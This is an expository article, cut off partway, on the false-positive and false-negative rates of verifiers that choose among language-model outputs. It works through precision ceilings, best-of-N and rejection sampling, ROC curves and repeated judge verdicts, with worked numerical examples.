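# Controlling the false-positive and false-negative rates of verifiers that select among AI outputs

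## What a verifier is and the two ways it can be wrong

In work on large language models, a verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output is correct. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Many systems therefore generate several candidate answers and keep one. The model that writes the candidates is called the generator, and the verifier accepts, rejects or scores them. The verifier makes a false positive error when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative error when it rejects a correct one.

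Drawing many outputs pays because a generator that usually fails on a problem often succeeds some of the time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them. The probability that at least one of N outputs is correct goes by the name coverage, or pass@N. If the generator is right on a problem with probability p, its base rate, and the draws are independent, then

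coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A base rate of 20% gives a coverage of 89% after ten draws. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average base rate can badly overstate coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example using 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average base rate of 27% on these problems, which would give 96% coverage after ten draws if they were all equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

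Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct, but a user wants one answer. With the same model on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When they used a majority vote or a trained scoring model to choose the final answer, the best improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods missed nearly all the extra correct answers.

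Commercial systems also select outputs this way. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepMind's AlphaCode, which filtered its programs with test cases, and Anthropic's Claude 4, which returned the best-scoring of several answers in its "high compute" mode. Developers also use verifiers to select model outputs as training data, so a verifier's mistakes can carry over to the next model.

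### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is an answer checker. It extracts the final answer from a response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives the standard example of how this fails. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", even though the two are equal. Answer checkers need a reference answer, so they are useful in training and benchmarking but of little use on a question nobody has answered yet.

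Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They can only catch mistakes that those inputs expose. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One generated program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers. A larger test suite that included decimals caught the error.

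Proof checkers such as Lean mechanically verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. Stroebl and colleagues class them as oracles, meaning that a proof that passes is certain to be correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

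Where no mechanical check exists, the verifier is usually a model. A reward model is a trained network that returns a number for a whole answer, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step. A language model can also act as a judge, which reads the answer, often reasons about it in text, and gives a verdict. Judges work in any domain, but their errors can be strange. As an example of a false positive, Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, reports a false negative from a verifier that required the construction of the Borel sets, a standard family of sets in analysis, to start from open intervals. It rejected a valid proof that started from closed intervals, although the two constructions are equivalent.

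*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studies verifiers that must name the first incorrect step of a solution. Like other verifiers, these can pass a flawed solution or reject a correct one, but they can also reject a flawed solution and name the wrong step.

### The two error rates, counted on 1,000 outputs

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs, 200 correct and 800 wrong. The verifier accepts 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

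| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Four further quantities come from reading along the rows:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, given that it is wrong: 80/800 = 10%.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR: 720/800 = 90%.
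- The false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that the verifier rejects an output, given that it is correct: 20/200 = 10%.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR: 180/200 = 90%.

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. From the first column, it is 180/260, or 69%. This is the figure that matters to someone who receives an accepted output. It is lower than the 90% TNR, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, because precision also depends on how many wrong outputs there were to begin with. Here they outnumber the correct ones four to one, so the verifier accepts 80 wrong outputs even though it makes a mistake on only one output in ten.

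In general,

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If both error rates stay at 10% but the problem is harder, so that only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, the verifier accepts 18 correct outputs and 98 wrong ones, and precision drops to 16%. On an easy problem with 800 correct outputs, it accepts 720 correct and 20 wrong, and precision is 97%. Precision therefore depends on the generator and the set of problems, so a figure measured for one combination does not carry over to another, even if the verifier's error rates do.

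Of the 740 rejected outputs, 720 are wrong, so a rejection is right 97% of the time, while an acceptance is right 69% of the time. For the quantities in the second column, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses q_neg for the share of rejected outputs that are wrong (97% here) and q_pos for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong (31% here).

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

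Some papers call that 31% the false positive rate, but from here on, FPR means only the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which is 10% in the table. Dorner and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi, and Iyengar all define it this way.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) uses "false positive rate" in the other sense, to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. To audit the tests in their dataset of contest problems, the researchers took 50 problems that a small model appeared to solve and read one accepted program for each. With the original tests, 62% of these programs were wrong. After the researchers generated more tests and dropped problems that still had too few, the figure was 4%. Neither figure measures the fraction of all wrong programs that would have passed the tests.

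The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that pass the tests, a larger share is wrong when weaker models wrote them. Iyengar, using samples released by Stroebl and colleagues, reports that the share of wrong programs that pass rises with the generator's ability, and presents this as a replication. Both findings can hold. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a weak generator is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, then out of 1,000 programs, 200 correct and 40 wrong ones pass, so 17% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong generator is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, then 900 correct and 30 wrong ones pass, so 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

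Papers also differ in what they count as correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution a "false positive" if it reaches the right final answer by flawed reasoning. Its false-positive rate is the share of such solutions among all those an answer checker marks as correct. If "correct" means only that the final answer is right, the same solution is a true positive. Either definition is reasonable, but error rates measured under different definitions are not comparable.

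Other papers use terms that are easier to translate. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, use the statistical terms "type I error" for false acceptance and "type II error" for false rejection. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues call TPR "completeness" and TNR "soundness". *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reverses the usual sense of a false positive. Its verifier detects dead ends, so a false positive is a promising state that the verifier wrongly marks for abandonment. *Theoria* (2026) uses "coverage" to mean the share of problems for which the verifier certifies an answer, which is unrelated to the term's use for repeated draws.

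### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A reward model returns a score, so someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as good enough. The false-positive and false-negative rates of any verifier that returns scores depend on this threshold.

Suppose the table above shows a verifier with its threshold at 0.5. The same verifier would have different error rates at other thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might leave 120 correct and 16 wrong outputs accepted, which would lower the FPR from 10% to 2% and raise precision to 88%, but also raise the FNR to 40%. Lowering it to 0.2 might let in 196 correct and 320 wrong outputs, for an FNR of only 2%, an FPR of 40% and precision of 38%.

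The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the verifier's error tradeoff at every threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Strict thresholds lie at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and lenient ones at the top right. A perfect verifier's curve passes through the top left corner, where it accepts every correct output and no wrong ones. An uninformative score gives the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR and precision equals the base rate. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point on the graph.

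Dorner and colleagues define the ROC curve for one fixed question. This matters because pooling questions can overstate how well a verifier chooses between answers to the same question. Iyengar measured a verifier's AUC, the area under its ROC curve, on a set of software issues. AUC is the chance that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one. It was 0.79 with all issues pooled but 0.75 within single issues. The verifier gave higher scores on easier issues, which raises the pooled AUC but doesn't help anyone choose between two candidate fixes for the same issue.

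### Rules for choosing one output

Rejection sampling draws outputs one at a time until the verifier accepts one, and returns it. The expected number of draws is 1 / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)). At the table's error rates this is 1,000/260, or about four draws, and at the stricter threshold of 0.8 it is a little over seven. The probability that the returned output is correct equals the precision.

A system with a fixed budget may instead draw N outputs and choose randomly among those the verifier accepts, giving no answer if it rejects them all. Drawing more outputs raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, but the chosen output still has a 69% chance of being correct, so the system's accuracy cannot exceed the verifier's precision.

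Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no threshold, since only the order of the scores matters. It always returns an output, even when every candidate is wrong.

Majority voting needs no separate verifier. It compares the final answers of the N outputs and returns the most common one. It can return the correct answer even when the generator is right only 20% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. But if 30% of the outputs share the same wrong answer, the vote will probably return that answer, and drawing more outputs makes this more likely. A weighted vote adds up the verifier scores for each answer instead of counting the outputs that gave it.

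Best-of-N with a trained verifier became a standard method for mathematical reasoning after Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They used GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They fine-tuned a generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels. The valuable wrong solutions in such a training set are those that look right. Wrong outputs or single steps that look right are called hard negatives. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

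Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of solutions that the smaller verifier had to rank. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to longer searches eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier. Each additional solution is another chance to get a wrong one that scores above all the correct ones.

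## How the two error rates limit accept-or-reject selection in theory

When a verifier only accepts or rejects, a short calculation gives the probability that the selected output is correct after any number of draws. It applies both to rejection sampling with a limit of N draws and to choosing at random among the accepted outputs of N draws. It assumes one problem with a fixed base rate p, fixed error rates and independent outputs, and counts giving no answer as a failure.

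### The success formula and its ceiling

On each draw, the verifier accepts a correct output with probability a = TPR × p, accepts a wrong output with probability b = FPR × (1 − p), or rejects the output. The total probability of acceptance is s = a + b.

A system that stops at the first acceptance delivers a correct answer on the first draw with probability a. To deliver one on the second draw, it needs a rejection followed by a correct acceptance, which has probability (1 − s)a. For the third draw the probability is (1 − s)²a, and so on. Adding up N of these terms gives

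S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Choosing at random among all the accepted outputs gives the same result as taking the first accepted one, because the outputs arrive in random order. Iyengar proves the formula by giving each output a random arrival time, and extends it to outputs from several generators with different base rates.

The first factor, a/s, is the precision. The second factor, 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one output. Only the second factor depends on N, and it approaches 1 as N grows, so the probability of success rises towards the precision but never exceeds it.

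In the earlier example, with a base rate of 20% and both error rates at 10%, a is 0.18, s is 0.26 and the ceiling is 69%. The table shows the probability of success for this verifier and for two improved versions of it.

| Draws | FPR 10%, FNR 10% | FPR halved to 5% | FNR halved to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 41% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 54% | 58% | 56% |
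| 10 | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| No limit | 69% | 82% | 70% |

Halving the FPR raises the ceiling by 13 points, but halving the FNR raises it by only one. With one or two draws, halving the FNR helps slightly more, because the system fails mostly by having nothing to return. Iyengar also proves that false positives can lower the success rate by at most N × FPR × (1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same TPR and no false positives. With an FPR of 0.1% and ten draws, this limit is less than one percentage point.

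*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of studies on how AI systems should spend computing power, argues for measuring coverage separately from "conditional selection accuracy", the probability that the system picks a correct output when at least one of the draws is correct. In the example, conditional selection accuracy is 90% with one draw, 80% with five and 74% with ten, and it approaches 69% as the number of draws grows. Coverage rises faster than this accuracy falls, so total success still improves, but by less and less.

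The ceiling also limits how far repeated sampling can make up for a weaker generator. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted outputs are, the weak model cannot catch up, no matter how many samples it draws. In the example, a model that is right 70% of the time on a single attempt without a verifier would stay ahead of the weak model.

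For a set of problems, the ceiling is the average of the individual problems' ceilings. Using the average base rate instead gives a figure that is too high. Suppose half the problems have a base rate of 38% and half have 2%, so the average is still 20%. With both error rates at 10%, the ceilings are 85% and 16%, which average to 50% rather than 69%. Iyengar shows that if the FPR exceeds some minimum on every problem, average success approaches its ceiling exponentially fast. If many problems have an FPR near zero, success may keep rising slowly over a much longer range of N.

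### The asymmetry theorem

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue from this ceiling that false positives do more damage than false negatives. The argument motivates PRISM, their method for training process reward models to make fewer false positives. Their theorem concerns best-of-N with a verifier whose only scores are 0 and 1, and it has two halves:

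- If the FPR is above zero and the FNR is zero, accuracy approaches p / (p + FPR × (1 − p)) as N grows. This limit is below 1, and it falls as the FPR rises.
- If the FPR is zero and the FNR is below 1, accuracy approaches 1.

The proof starts from the formula above with one added term. Best-of-N always returns something, so when the verifier rejects every output, the system returns one of the rejected ones. The added term is therefore (1 − s)ᴺ times the share of rejected outputs that are correct, which is 2.7% in the running example. It raises accuracy with one draw from 18% to the base rate of 20%, but after ten draws it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. Agrawal and colleagues drop this term for large N, set one error rate to zero at a time and take the limit.

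In the second half of the theorem, every accepted output is correct, so false negatives only increase the number of draws needed to get an acceptance. At a base rate of 20%, a verifier with no errors needs 14 draws for a 95% chance of success. One that rejects half of the correct outputs needs 29, and one that rejects 90% of them needs 149. The paper concludes that developers should reduce false positives first, because they cap the success rate, while false negatives only delay success.

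### When a verifier makes both errors

Each half of the theorem removes one kind of error, but most verifiers make both. Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by the TPR gives the general ceiling:

ceiling = p / (p + (1 − p) × FPR/TPR).

The ceiling depends on the error rates only through the ratio of TPR to FPR, so false negatives also lower it whenever there are any false positives. Rejecting more correct outputs leaves fewer of them among the accepted ones, while the number of accepted wrong outputs stays the same. If the TPR in the example falls from 90% to 45%, the ceiling drops from 69% to 53%. Doubling the FPR from 10% to 20% has the same effect.

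The advice to reduce false positives first is still sound for a verifier that already accepts most correct outputs. At a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the ratio TPR/FPR is 9. Eliminating false negatives would raise it only to 10, whereas cutting the FPR to 1% would raise it to 90. The case is weaker for a verifier with a TPR of 30%, because eliminating false negatives would more than triple the ratio.

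The second half of the theorem also fails if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, because a is then zero, and so is S_N for every N. Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give evidence that it does in *VerifierBench*, where they had language models write verification programs for 222 tasks and ran the programs on correct and incorrect solutions. In the records they analysed for nine models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution tested, right or wrong. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up tool that the task allowed.

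An average TPR can hide the fact that a verifier rejects every correct output on some problems. Suppose a verifier makes no false positives, accepts every correct output on two thirds of the problems and accepts none on the rest. Its average TPR is 67%. If its TPR were 67% on every problem, enough draws would bring success to 100%, but its actual success rate levels off at 67% however many outputs the system draws.

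In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model a system that generates candidates, keeps those its verifier accepts and retrains on them, and they ask when it will eventually find every correct item in a finite domain. Their theorem allows false negatives, provided the probability of accepting each undiscovered correct item, not just the average across items, stays above some fixed minimum.

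The asymmetry can reverse when the verifier judges partial solutions. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* analyses a solver that explores a tree of partial solutions and uses a verifier to decide whether to continue or turn back. Wrongly continuing down a dead branch adds a limited amount of work, because the tree is finite and the solver eventually explores the other branches. Wrongly abandoning a viable branch can lose the solution for good, and this risk builds up along the path. The paper's lower bound on the solve rate is (1 − α)ᴹ, where α is the probability of wrongly abandoning a viable state and M is the average number of branch points on a path. With α at 5% and 20 branch points, the bound is 36%. Independent draws of whole answers avoid this problem because each draw starts afresh.

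### The ratio needed for a target precision

The ceiling formula can also run backwards, from a desired precision to the verifier it requires. For a target precision P, the condition is

TPR/FPR ≥ (P / (1 − P)) × ((1 − p) / p).

To reach a target precision, the ratio of a verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) to its false-positive rate (FPR) must be at least the target odds that an accepted output is correct, multiplied by the odds that a generated output is wrong. For 95% precision, the target odds are 19 to 1. If 2% of the generator's outputs are correct, the odds that an output is wrong are 49 to 1, so the verifier must accept correct outputs at 931 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With a TPR of 90%, its FPR must be below 0.1%.

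| Base rate | Ratio for 80% precision | Ratio for 95% precision | Ratio for 99% precision | Highest FPR for 95% precision, if TPR is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 19 | 99 | 4.7% |
| 20% | 16 | 76 | 396 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 196 | 931 | 4,851 | 0.097% |

The requirement is hardest to meet on problems that the generator rarely solves, which is where sampling seems most useful. Drawing more samples does not relax the requirement, because it does not depend on N.

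Avestimehr and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for a system that searches for new results. Only correct outputs that the system has not found before count as progress, and these become rarer as it finds the easy ones. If they fall from 2% of outputs to 0.2%, while the share of wrong outputs stays about the same, the tolerable FPR also falls about tenfold. A verifier that was good enough at the start can therefore later accept more wrong results than new correct ones.

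A low acceptance rate is a warning that the accepted outputs may be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers problems on which the verifier first accepts an output after N draws, so the observed acceptance rate is about 1/N. It proves that the expected share of wrong outputs among these acceptances rises with N. Suppose, for example, that the verifier accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones, and that the observed acceptance rate equals the true rate. If it accepts one output in ten, about 9% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it accepts one in 50, about half are wrong. If it accepts one in 100, false positives account for all the acceptances, which therefore give no evidence that the generator ever solved the problem.

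### When every output is wrong

If all N outputs are wrong, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of them is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᴺ.

If a verifier has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one incorrect output is 10% when it checks ten incorrect outputs, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000. To keep this risk below 5% for 100 incorrect outputs, the FPR must be about 0.05%. As a rule of thumb, the highest permitted FPR is the acceptable risk divided by the number of incorrect outputs.

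A generator whose base rate of correct outputs is 2% will still produce 100 wrong outputs in a row 13% of the time. On problems beyond the generator's ability, every output is wrong. Iyengar reports that 26 of the 500 software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 175 systems with public results. On problems like these, any output the verifier accepts is a false positive, and each extra draw makes a false positive more likely.

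The relevant FPR is the rate on that problem, and using an average across problems can overstate the risk. Suppose a test suite accepts every wrong program on 1% of problems and none on the rest. Its average FPR is 1%, but the chance of accepting a wrong program on a randomly chosen problem is 1% whether the system draws one program or 100. Iyengar found a milder version of this pattern in programming-contest tests, whose FPR was zero on most problems and much higher on a few.

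Best-of-N without a threshold always returns an answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers learn which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough. Such a model can therefore pick the least bad of many unacceptable answers. In their experiments, such failures more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. They propose letting people reject all the answers when collecting training data, which gives the score a meaningful zero point, and returning an answer only if its score is high enough.

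### The cost of delivering a wrong answer

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but a subtle bug in released software can be much worse than an unfinished task. Stroebl and colleagues give a correct answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0 and a wrong answer a cost, here called c. For one problem with known rates, a system that stops at the first acceptance has an expected reward of

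((a − c × b) / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

N affects the size of this reward but not its sign. If a is greater than c × b, every further draw raises the expected reward, and the system should continue until the verifier accepts something. If a is smaller, every draw lowers it, and the system should not start. In the running example a is 0.18 and b is 0.08, so sampling breaks even when c is 2.25. Equivalently, sampling raises the expected reward when the precision exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 50% if a wrong answer loses as much reward as a correct one earns and 80% if it loses four times as much.

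The choice is all or nothing because a rejection provides no new information when the rates are already known, so the second draw has the same chances as the first. Subtracting a fixed amount for each draw doesn't change this, since it lowers the value of every draw equally. But a system that draws all N outputs at once has a finite best N even on a single problem, because the amount is also subtracted for outputs that turn out to be unnecessary.

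Real systems usually don't know how hard a problem is, so each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues represent this with two kinds of problem, using rates they measured for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with extensive tests. In their setup, 58% of the problems are easy, and the generator solves these 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

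Precision under these rates is 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. If a wrong answer costs 1, the break-even precision is 50%, so the best policy would be to keep trying on easy problems and never attempt hard ones. The system cannot tell them apart at the start, but it can update its estimate:

- Before the first draw, the probability that the problem is hard is 42%, and the draw has an expected value of +0.45.
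- After one rejection, the probability is 83%, and the next draw is worth +0.07.
- After two rejections, the probability is 97%, and the next draw is worth −0.06.

The system should therefore stop after two attempts. By then, most easy problems have an accepted program, and the remaining problems are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. With the same rates, the best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7 and one if it is 2. If the penalty is above about 5, even the first attempt is not worth making. If it is below about 0.6, hard problems are worth attempting too, and the number of attempts needs no limit.

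This also explains why, across a mixed set of problems, answers accepted later are wrong more often than those accepted earlier, even though precision on any one problem is the same at every draw. The problems that still have no accepted answer at later draws are harder.

### Repeated checks on the same output

One remedy for an unreliable verdict is to collect several verdicts on each output and accept the output if the majority are favourable. This works well when the verdicts are independent. Three independent verdicts, each with error rates of 10%, give a majority verdict with error rates of 2.8%, which raises the ceiling in the running example from 69% to 90%. The Condorcet jury theorem states that if independent voters are each right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

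Verdicts from language models are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the majority verdict of nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, whereas the theorem predicts about 94% for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Differences in how hard the items were explained only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy, so most of it came from the judges making the same mistakes for other reasons.

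Iyengar's model of repeated checks gives each output its own probability of winning a favourable verdict. Some wrong outputs fool almost no one, while others fool most judges most of the time. A majority vote exaggerates these tendencies. It pushes the acceptance rate of an output towards 100% if most verdicts favour it, and towards zero if most go against it. Let T₁ and F₁ be the TPR and FPR of a single verdict, and let T_k and F_k be the rates for a majority of k verdicts, with k odd. The majority has a lower precision ceiling than a single verdict exactly when

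F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

In words, repeated checking lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In an example from Iyengar, 40% of outputs are correct. The verifier always accepts 90% of the correct outputs and never accepts the other 10%, so the TPR is 90% for any number of verdicts. Among wrong outputs, 60% are persuasive, and the verifier accepts them with probability 75% on each verdict. It accepts the other 40% with probability 5%, so a single verdict has an FPR of 47%. Taking the majority of more verdicts raises the FPR toward 60%, because the majority eventually accepts all the persuasive wrong outputs. The precision ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%.

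A large majority vote can raise the ceiling even when it raises the FPR, as long as the TPR grows by a larger factor. If every correct output is instead accepted in each verdict with probability 60%, the vote raises the TPR from 60% to 100% and the FPR from 47% to 60%, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. In Iyengar's data, whether real judges met this condition depended on the benchmark.

If each judge's errors are completely repeatable, so that every output passes either all of its checks or none, extra checks change neither error rate and only use more computing power. The condition concerns the ceiling, so it is decisive only when N is large. With few draws, a majority vote that accepts more correct outputs can raise success even if it lowers precision, because the system is less likely to have nothing to return.

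## Choosing the highest-scoring output and the shape of the ROC curve

A verifier that gives scores can act as many different accept-or-reject verifiers, one for each threshold. Dorner and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for independent draws on a single question, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the generator's base rate p and the verifier's ROC curve for that question. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore select equally well, even if they work differently or score on different scales.

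### Rejection sampling along the curve

Let T(F) be the verifier's TPR when its threshold gives an FPR of F. As before, rejection sampling needs C = 1 / (p × T(F) + (1 − p) × F) draws on average, and its accuracy is the verifier's precision, C × p × T(F).

At a given base rate, the accuracy depends only on the ratio T(F)/F, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the verifier's point on the curve. As the threshold rises, the point slides towards the bottom left corner, and this ratio approaches the slope of the curve itself at an FPR of zero. If that slope is m, accuracy approaches

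m × p / (m × p + 1 − p).

This is the accept-or-reject ceiling with m in place of TPR/FPR. The ceiling does not apply if some correct outputs score above every wrong one. In that case, the curve starts above the origin, at height T(0), and accuracy reaches 100% in a finite number of draws, 1/(p × T(0)).

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) explains that the slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among correct outputs than among wrong ones. If the slope never rises from left to right, the curve is concave, and a higher score is always at least as strong evidence that an output is correct as a lower one. Dorner and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold then never lowers accuracy. On a non-concave curve, some high scores are weaker evidence than lower ones, so a stricter threshold can lower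 accuracy.

The accuracy gained from the first few extra draws depends on the top-right end of the curve, where the verifier rejects only its lowest-scoring outputs. If those outputs are all wrong, accuracy rises by the base rate, p, per extra draw. With a base rate of 20%, increasing the average number of draws from 1 to 1.1 raises accuracy from 20% to 22%. If the lowest-scoring outputs are correct as often as the others, the extra draws don't improve accuracy.

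Some systems deliberately operate near the strict end of the ROC curve. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search for olympiad proofs that accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts, eight from each of two models, are favourable. In a test, adding eight verdicts from a more permissive third model removed only two of the 25 accepted proofs, both of which were correct.

### Best-of-N and the precision of the top scores

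Best-of-N has no threshold, but a similar calculation works. A given output wins if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower. Let H(y) be the share of all outputs that score below y, and let Y be the score of a randomly chosen correct output. Iyengar shows that the probability of returning a correct answer is

P_N = N × p × (average of H(Y)ᴺ⁻¹).

Real scores often come in a limited number of bands, with ties inside a band broken at random. If R_b is the share of outputs in band b or lower, the formula becomes

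P_N = sum over bands of (R_bᴺ − R_{b−1}ᴺ) × (precision within band b).

The first bracket is the probability that the best score falls in band b. The table applies this to the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Precision within band | Chance that the best of 5 is here | Chance that the best of 10 is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 120 | 16 | 88% | 52% | 77% |
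| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 64 | 48% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 16 | 240 | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| Below 0.2 | 4 | 480 | 1% | 3% | under 1% |

Best-of-5 is right 60% of the time and best-of-10 is right 77% of the time. As N grows, the highest-scoring output almost always comes from the top band, so accuracy approaches that band's precision, 88%. Accepting any output that scores above 0.5 gives an accuracy of at most 69%. If a finer scale made scores above 0.95 the top band, and only half of those outputs were correct, best-of-N accuracy would approach 50% instead.

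The highest scores are not always more reliable than an ordinary favourable verdict. Iyengar tested a score that combines many verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than selecting with a single judge call.

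Dorner and colleagues write the accuracy of best-of-N as an integral over the ROC curve and prove that this accuracy has the same limit as that of rejection sampling. They also prove that if the curve is concave, drawing more samples never lowers accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 samples, so if the samples were independent, the ROC curves must have been non-concave on at least some problems.

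An ROC curve can be non-concave even when correct answers score higher on average. Suppose scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. A random correct output beats a random wrong one 71% of the time, but wrong outputs dominate the highest scores because their scores are more spread out. If 20% of all outputs are correct, then 36% of those scoring about 1.8 are correct. This falls to 13% at a score of 4, and to 3% at a score of 5. About one output in 300 scores above 4, and about one in 3,000 scores above 5. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N therefore rises at first and then declines towards zero. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports signs of this pattern in real reward models, where correct responses had higher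 average scores but wrong ones may dominate the highest scores.

### Why rejection sampling does better for the same number of draws

With two draws, best-of-N has a simple formula. Both outputs are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case, the verifier picks the correct one with a probability equal to the area under the curve (AUC), so

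accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC.

Even with a perfect verifier, the second draw adds only p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, or 16 percentage points when p is 20%. Rejection sampling with a perfect verifier initially adds 20 points per extra draw.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when its threshold is set so that it uses N draws on average. Rejection sampling can stop after one draw if the first output scores well and continue if the first several score badly. Best-of-N always uses N draws and has to return the highest-scoring output even if they all score badly.

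The comparison has practical limits. Rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, and the amount of compute it needs for any one question is unpredictable. The theorem also uses a separate threshold for each question, while a real system usually uses one for all of them.

### Two verifiers with the same area under the curve

AUC summarises the whole ROC curve in one number, but two verifiers with the same AUC can have very different limits. Suppose the base rate is 20% and two verifiers both have an AUC of 2/3:

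- The square-root verifier has TPR = √FPR.
- The two-line verifier has a curve made of two straight lines, from the origin to the point where FPR is 1/6 and TPR is 1/2, and from there to the top right corner. A pass-or-fail test with those error rates gives this curve if ties are broken at random.

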